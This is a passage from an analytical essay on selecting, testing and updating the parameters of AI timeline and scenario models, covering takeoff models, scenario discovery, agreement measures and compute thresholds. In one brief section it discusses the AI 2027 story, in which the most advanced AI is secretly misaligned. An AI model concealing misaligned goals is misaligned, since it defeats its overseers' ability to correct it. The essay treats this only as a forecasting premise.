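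In December 2025 the same group replaced both models with a single one, the *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model*. It has three stages: AI automates coding, then learns to choose good research directions (which the group calls "research taste"), and finally improves itself without human researchers. Its inputs include the growth of computing power and of the human workforce, and how well AI can replace one with the other.

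In the last stage, the speed depends mainly on three parameters: how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than typical ones, how fast AI's research taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The old takeoff model assumed that each doubling of research speed would take about 30% less time than the last, so progress would accelerate sharply. With the new model's median values, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only source of progress. In 38% of simulations, each doubling still takes less time than the last.

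With comparable settings, the superhuman coder arrives about five years later in the new model than in the old one. The group attributes roughly one of those years to new parameter estimates and another to slower growth in computing power and staff. The other three came from changes in how the model handles AI's contribution to research and the need for computing power to run experiments. Most of the revision therefore came from the links between parameters rather than their values.

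### Finding out which parameters matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when one of its inputs changes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, 2026) reports that one of the 33 parameters in the new AI Futures model, the one that governs whether time horizons accelerate, could by itself move the predicted date of coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

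Kwa thought this gave too much weight to something nobody can measure well, so he built a model with eight parameters and no time horizons. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, *C* computing power, *L* the number of human researchers and *f* the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Then:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* · *S*))^v)

The first equation gives the speed of software progress. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI can do half of all tasks, there are twice as many people for each remaining task. The second equation gives how much automation increases as software improves and computing power grows, and *E* is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. The equations form a loop, so they can't be represented in a causal diagram that doesn't allow loops.

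With Kwa's ranges, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. Two parameter values delay it most: a high β, meaning that software improvements quickly become harder to find, and a low *v*, meaning that better AI automates only a few more tasks. The relative importance of researchers and computing power, set by α and ζ, has little effect on the date because both resources grow so fast in the model.

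The smaller model is easier to check, and Kwa sees the similar dates as evidence that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust. But the smaller model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it is of little use for studying how AI would go from matching human researchers to superintelligence. Estimating how long governments would have to react at that point still requires some version of the larger model.

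The AI Futures group also looked for a better parameter than the time horizon. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simple version, Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and expects AI to replace human coders when the uplift reaches 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

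The new model's advantage is a clearer endpoint. Lifland's original range for the required time horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years. That is almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months each. In the full version of the new model, the required uplift is 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months.

However, nobody knows the present uplift. Anthropic employees estimated it at about 4 in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low. In the simple version, starting from 4 gives 13 months and starting from 1.04 gives 44. The group has replaced an uncertain target with an uncertain starting point, which is probably an improvement because better studies can measure the present uplift, but no study can measure the time horizon of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

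### An economic model

The models discussed so far take the growth of computing power as an input. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes GATE, a model of the whole economy that also calculates investment in AI, because automation affects output and some of that output is reinvested in AI. Its main parameters include how much computing power it would take to train AI that can do every task, how much less would be enough for the first 20% of tasks, and how quickly research makes software more efficient. With median parameter values, AGI arrives in 2034 in the model.

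Epoch AI reports that more than a fifth of the economy's yearly output could go into AI even when the share of work that AI can ever automate is uncertain, so this result apparently doesn't depend much on that share. The date of AGI probably depends much more on how fast computing power and software improve. In Tom Davidson's older model, which has a similar structure, updating those two inputs moved the date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

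Epoch AI says GATE needs calibration against real data before it can produce realistic predictions. For now, it is more useful for exploring how investment and automation affect each other. An economic planner like Korinek's finance ministry might still prefer it to a model that predicts the month in which coding will be automated but leaves out wages and investment.

### What one story leaves fixed

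*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on whether the leading American project keeps racing or slows down. Almost everything before that choice is the same. In both, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, superintelligence follows within months, and the most advanced AI is secretly misaligned. So a government can't learn from the story whether slowing down would be worthwhile if alignment turned out to be easy, or what to do first if AI this advanced took until 2035.

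The story in *AI 2027* isn't a central forecast. When it came out, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, though 2027 was among the most likely single years. AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) puts the probability of the AI having the particular goal it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%, since any exact goal is unlikely. Detail is useful because it forces writers to explain how one event leads to the next and gives them something to check against reality. For example, the 2026 update estimates that AI progress is going at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. But a team that wants to know where a policy fails has to run the model many times with varying parameters.

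### Choosing parameters after the model has run

Scenario discovery reverses the usual order. Instead of choosing two or three parameters and building scenarios from them, the researcher runs a model with all its parameters varying and then looks for the few that best explain where a policy fails. Bryant and Lempert (2010) set out the method roughly as follows:

1. Choose a policy and define what counts as failure.
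2. Run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of values.
3. Mark the runs in which the policy fails.
4. Use an algorithm to find a region, defined by limits on a few parameters, that contains many failures and few successes.
5. Describe that region as a scenario.

A common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the high or low end of one parameter's range. Each time, it chooses the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. Parameters that it never cuts don't appear in the scenario.

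Two measures describe how good a region is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and density is the share of runs inside it that are failures. Suppose a government plans a licensing agency that will take three years to set up, and the policy fails if AI automates nearly all AI research before the agency opens. In an invented set of 1,000 runs, this happens in 200. The algorithm finds that most failures occur when software improvements stay easy to find and better AI quickly automates more tasks. Adding a third condition, that AI already does a large share of research today, narrows the region:

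| Region | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Two parameters | 180 | 150 | 150/200 = 75% | 150/180 = 83% |
| Three parameters | 120 | 114 | 114/200 = 57% | 114/120 = 95% |

Adding the third parameter makes the scenario more reliable as a warning, but it misses more of the danger. Suppose the government will switch to an emergency plan whenever the world looks like the scenario. With two parameters, it switches unnecessarily in 30 runs and fails to switch in 50 runs where it should have. With three, it has 6 false alarms and 86 missed failures. The third parameter therefore avoids 24 false alarms but adds 36 missed failures, so using it is better only if a false alarm does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a missed failure. For most dangers from AI, the government should probably use two parameters.

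Choosing parameters this way is more disciplined than voting on them in a workshop, and it ties each one to a particular policy. A different policy, or a stricter definition of failure, could produce a different scenario from the same model. The results also depend on each parameter's range, since a parameter that varies only slightly will seldom explain many failures. If the researcher samples all combinations evenly, failure in 20% of runs doesn't mean a 20% chance of failure.

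A parameter's computed importance also holds only within the model. If the model has no parameter for a government-ordered slowdown, the algorithm can't show that a slowdown would keep the policy from failing. The AI Futures group's forecasts, for example, assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The algorithm also can't show that a parameter matters if its value never varies. Applied to the original AI 2027 model, it could have shown that accelerating time horizons were dangerous for a slow policy, but not that the rate of acceleration mattered, because that rate was 10% in every accelerating run.

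## How can a chosen set be tested, and when should it change?

An algorithm can't show that its model lacks a parameter, so people have to look for bad choices themselves. No set is uniquely correct, but any of these results is a sign of a fault:

- Adding a parameter reverses the advice.
- Removing a parameter changes nothing.
- Two parameters always move together.
- People who look at the same evidence can't agree on a parameter's value.
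- A second team with the same question reaches different advice.

### Adding and removing parameters

Suppose a government must choose between licensing AI developers and relying on voluntary promises. Its study varies when AGI arrives and how many developers there are, and licensing scores 9 on average while promises score 4. Then somebody asks how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Licensing's score of 9 depended on an unstated assumption that the lag is long. If the lag is short, promises still score 4, but licensing scores only 1 because anyone can download a dangerous model without a licence.

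If *q* is the probability of a short lag, the average score of licensing is

9(1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 9 − 8*q*

This is higher than 4 only if *q* is below 0.625.

A team can't test every parameter it might add, but it can look for candidates by asking what would have to be true for the losing option to be best. It can also try parameters from other studies of the same decision, and a few that it rejected early on.

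To find a parameter that doesn't affect the advice, the team merges the scenarios that differ only in that parameter and checks whether their advice differed. It should remove one parameter at a time and repeat the test after each removal. Suppose the study includes both the lag of open models and the number of companies that publish their best models, and each predicts the other well. The team could drop either one without changing the advice, but dropping both would remove information that the advice depends on.

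### Parameters that move together

In the invented example of cross-impact balances, the only two consistent configurations differed in all three parameters. Any one value therefore determines the other two, so one parameter would distinguish the configurations as well as three. The team should either merge the parameters or question the scores.

Merging is a bet that the parameters will go on moving together. For language models, pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies commit to limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied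 that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. These are the figures for four OpenAI models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A team that had merged "loss" and "capability" into one parameter could not have described o3.

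### Can observers agree on a value?

The test here is to have two people judge the same evidence separately. Suppose two analysts each read 100 briefings on relations between the US and China and decide whether rivalry is escalating. Each answers yes ten times, and they agree on 86 briefings. This sounds good, but they both said yes to only three. If each had picked ten briefings at random, they would have agreed on about 82 anyway, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

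κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these analysts need a clearer definition.

A definition with a number in it can fail too. The Centre for Future Generations counts AI research as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces the main estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds the staff's estimates of their own productivity, and Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) adds Anthropic's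 measure of how much research its model Claude does.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's judgement of how fast capabilities improve, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times as fast; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in scores on Anthropic's capability index, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times as high |
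| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% |
| Share in which Claude takes some part | Over 90% |

An observer who relies on the index would answer no to the Centre's question, but one who relies on the staff might answer yes. Both sets of figures could be accurate. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineers do only part of the work, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. The Centre asks about the "entire" process, which favours the lower figures, but it doesn't say how to measure the speed-up.

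Outsiders can't verify how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic and METR have both seen the private figures, but they describe them differently. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A study that uses this speedup as a parameter should state how it is measured and include an "unknown" value for when the evidence is secret.

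### What a second team can show

A second team should choose its own parameters for the same question, options and aims. If it chooses different ones and still gives the same advice, the advice probably doesn't depend much on the choice of parameters. If the advice differs, the teams can exchange parameters one at a time until one team's advice changes. If no exchange changes either team's advice, the disagreement is about the scores or probabilities rather than the choice of parameters.

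This last outcome is quite likely for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a RAND review, observes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. So different advice from a second team is a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence that either set is bad.

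### Evidence that selection changes results

The best evidence comes from climate research. In 2012 Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied cross-impact balances to the climate scenarios of 2000, whose axes were globalisation and the priority given to economic growth. They found that the four main storylines differed widely in internal consistency, and that the set underrepresented futures in which development relies heavily on carbon. O'Neill and colleagues later reviewed the same scenarios using different criteria and found another gap, a world in which mitigation is easy but adaptation is difficult. Either gap could matter to someone who used the scenarios to plan.

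Even with good parameters, researchers can lose important futures when they pick a few configurations to write up. In 2016 Henrik Carlsen and colleagues proposed picking scenarios in which a policy is vulnerable and which differ from each other as much as possible. Suppose a study has three yes-or-no parameters, which give eight configurations, and the team has time to write four stories. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, the team could choose 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of these differ in two parameters, and every combination of values for any two parameters appears exactly once. If a policy fails whenever the first two answers are both yes, story 110 will expose the failure. A team that chose 000, 001, 010 and 011 would miss it, because the first answer is no in all four. But spreading the stories across these three parameters may not help if the policy fails because of a fourth parameter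 that the study left out.

For AI, the evidence is mostly about definitions. Sarma and colleagues compare two targets from the same surveys of AI researchers: high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and the full automation of labour. These are the median dates:

| Target | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
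| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

The two dates in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. A planner dividing timelines into short and long could therefore put the same respondents' views in either group, depending on which survey question the planner uses.

Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The wargames come closer than the surveys to testing parameter choice, but participants weren't comparing complete sets. The effect of a definition is also hard to separate from the beliefs of the people who preferred it.

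One remedy is to divide the arrival of AGI into three stages: when a system first has the ability, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. Sarma and colleagues would base safety measures on the first stage, since a dangerous ability can do harm before most people have access to it. Governments can base labour policy on the third. A single parameter called "arrival of AGI" would give safety and labour planners the same date, and at least one group would probably prepare at the wrong time.

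### What automated tools leave to the analyst

Two tools from 2026 automate much of the work of building scenarios. Polyscene, which searches for possible sequences of events, did fairly well in its test on wars. Abdelwahed and colleagues also tested it on four shipping routes, starting from January 2021 and allowing up to five events. For each route it found three outcomes, such as a closed route, diverted ships, or both. Its scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the production stops of January 2024.

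The analyst still has to supply the possible events, the actors and their aims, the parameters that distinguish one outcome from another, the organisation's concerns, and the future it expects. One missing entry can remove an important scenario, because Polyscene rejects any action that neither serves the actor's aims, directly or through later events, nor responds to someone else. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the software with a simplified version of an exercise at the oil company Shell, whose planners had considered a disruption of supply before the 1973 embargo. If the analyst forgot to enter that the oil producers wanted an embargo, Polyscene would discard the scenario in which they impose one.

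Ross and Ross used one language model to simulate a panel of five energy experts, and they also automated the selection of parameters. People set the question, the years, the experts' fields and a maximum number of parameters. The model then chose the 15 parameters and defined their values. A second simulated panel, made up of stakeholders, weighed goals such as public acceptance against faster construction and picked a preferred future. This last step is hard to justify for real policy, because simulated citizens can't consent on behalf of real ones.

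To measure how robust a scenario is, Ross and Ross change the scores at random and count how often the scenario remains consistent. The 15 parameters stay the same throughout, so a high count is not evidence that they were the right ones. The tool could help test that too, because runs are easy to repeat. A team could have several different models each choose a list, then examine the parameters that appear on only some of the lists. Agreement between the models would be weak evidence for a parameter, since they may have been trained on much the same text, but a parameter that few models suggest would be valuable if including it reversed the study's advice.

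Language models wrote most of the first draft of a review by Sarma and colleagues, and the errors in it suggest what people would have to check. The human researchers found invented citations, outdated facts and distinct concepts treated as one. They saw no sign that the errors biased the analysis in one direction, but worried that different models might share blind spots. In a list of parameters, treating distinct concepts as one would be the most damaging of these errors, because every later step depends on the definitions.

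### How sets age

A set of parameters that passes every test can fail them a year later. The Centre for Future Generations finished its scenarios in April 2025 and counted open-weight models as powerful if their training took more than 10²⁷ operations. This threshold was a reasonable guess because the Centre put the largest training run of 2024 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and even its slowest scenario started with growth of 2.5 times a year, enough to pass 10²⁷ in 2025.

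Some of the best models turned out to need much less training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and IT之家 reports that these included some that advanced the frontier. If a developer released the weights of such a model, the Centre's test would not count it as a powerful open-weight model.

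A rough calculation shows how fast such a test can go out of date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, a threshold of *T*₀ operations represents the same ability after *t* years as

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ / 6ᵗ

The computing power needed for the same result falls from 10²⁷ to about 5 × 10²⁵ over the 20 months from April 2025 to December 2026. The direction matters more than the exact figure, because Anthropic thinks it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, and a developer of open models may need more computing power.

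Epoch AI expected more models to cross any fixed threshold as companies train larger ones, leaving regulators to either cope with a large number or raise the threshold. Anthropic has instead recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower theirs to 10²⁵. Both can be right, because Epoch AI was concerned about the number of models a regulator must deal with, and Anthropic about capable models that escape the rules. The Centre's parameter is meant to track misuse, so its threshold needs to be lowered.

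The test for automated research is whether AI has made progress three times as fast. That speedup is hard to measure, and a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish a company whose progress has doubled from one where AI makes no difference. The set therefore has no scenario for a government that would begin emergency preparations at a twofold speedup. The Centre should also specify what the speedup is relative to. METR compares Anthropic's progress with a period in which its researchers already used AI. If AI made research 1.2 times as fast during that period and caused all of the later doubling, the speedup compared with no AI would be 2.4.

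Timelines have shifted even more. The shortest value in Kilian and colleagues' 2022 survey was "less than 20 years". Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI, under a fairly undemanding definition, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They also report that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Both of these recent forecasts fall under "less than 20 years", but a planner needs to separate them because, in the 2024 grid of governance strategies, the advice for when alignment is easy changes from racing to cooperating once timelines exceed five years.

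### Repairing a set

These examples call for three different repairs:

| What has happened | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the value | The result of the 2024 US presidential election, one of the Centre's rejected candidates | Turn the parameter into a stated assumption |
| The question still matters, but the test no longer answers it | Open-weight models above 10²⁷ operations | Keep the parameter and replace the test |
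| The test works, but the values group together cases that need different advice | Advanced AI in under 20 years | Divide the values again |

A flawed test can easily make a parameter look settled. Someone who sees no open model above 10²⁷ operations might drop the parameter when they should fix the test. A settled parameter can also become uncertain again. The 2024 election is over, but a study that runs to 2035 also covers the 2028 and 2032 elections.

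A replacement test needs as much scrutiny as the old one. Sarma and colleagues point out that training inputs are fairly easy to observe but don't determine what a model can do, and that developers can stay just below a threshold. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but the leading ones often stop distinguishing between models within two years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators keep updating the compute threshold and add other metrics. For open-weight models, a team could use a low compute threshold to decide which models to examine, then count a model as powerful if it can help with a serious attack.

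Reviewing the set once a year may be too slow. Four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report* needed two updates between its annual editions. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI completes software projects that take several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Such triggers need precise definitions. Anthropic's figures would meet the second one if "automates" meant that Claude takes part in the work, but not if it meant that Claude leads it.

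### Keeping results comparable

Every change to the set makes it harder to compare a new study with an old one. Suppose the 2022 survey of AI experts had covered only the full automation of labour, and the 2023 survey only high-level machine intelligence. The median would have moved from 2164 to 2047, and readers might have concluded that experts had brought their forecasts forward by 117 years. The median actually moved forward by 13 years for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years for full automation.

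Keeping a question's wording the same doesn't always keep its answers comparable over time. Someone who expected advanced AI in 2044 would have answered "20 to 40 years" in 2022 but "under 20 years" in 2026, so a repeated survey would show shorter timelines even if nobody had changed their mind. Calendar dates avoid this, although the earliest period gets shorter every year and eventually ends.

A team that divides a parameter's values again can keep the old boundaries and add new ones within the old ranges. For example, "under 5 years", "5 to 10" and "10 to 20" can still be combined into "under 20". For the speed of AI research, the ranges "under 1.5 times", "1.5 to 3", "3 to 10" and "over 10" keep the Centre's yes-or-no cutoff at 3 and put Anthropic's doubling in a separate range, "1.5 to 3".

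A new test usually has no such simple relation to the old one, so the team should use both for a while. If the same models have results on two benchmarks, those results show how much harder one is than the other. Ho and colleagues extend this idea to many benchmarks and place all the models on a single scale, including models that have no benchmark in common. The same approach could connect an old measure of open-weight models to a new one, if enough models have results on both.

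How much effort to spend on keeping results comparable when parameters change depends on the user. A ministry with one decision to make next month should use the best current parameters and ignore the old ones. An agency that watches for danger over several years needs a continuous record and a safeguard against changing a definition because the result is unwelcome. It can publish the reason for each change and report the advice under both the old and new versions for at least one edition.
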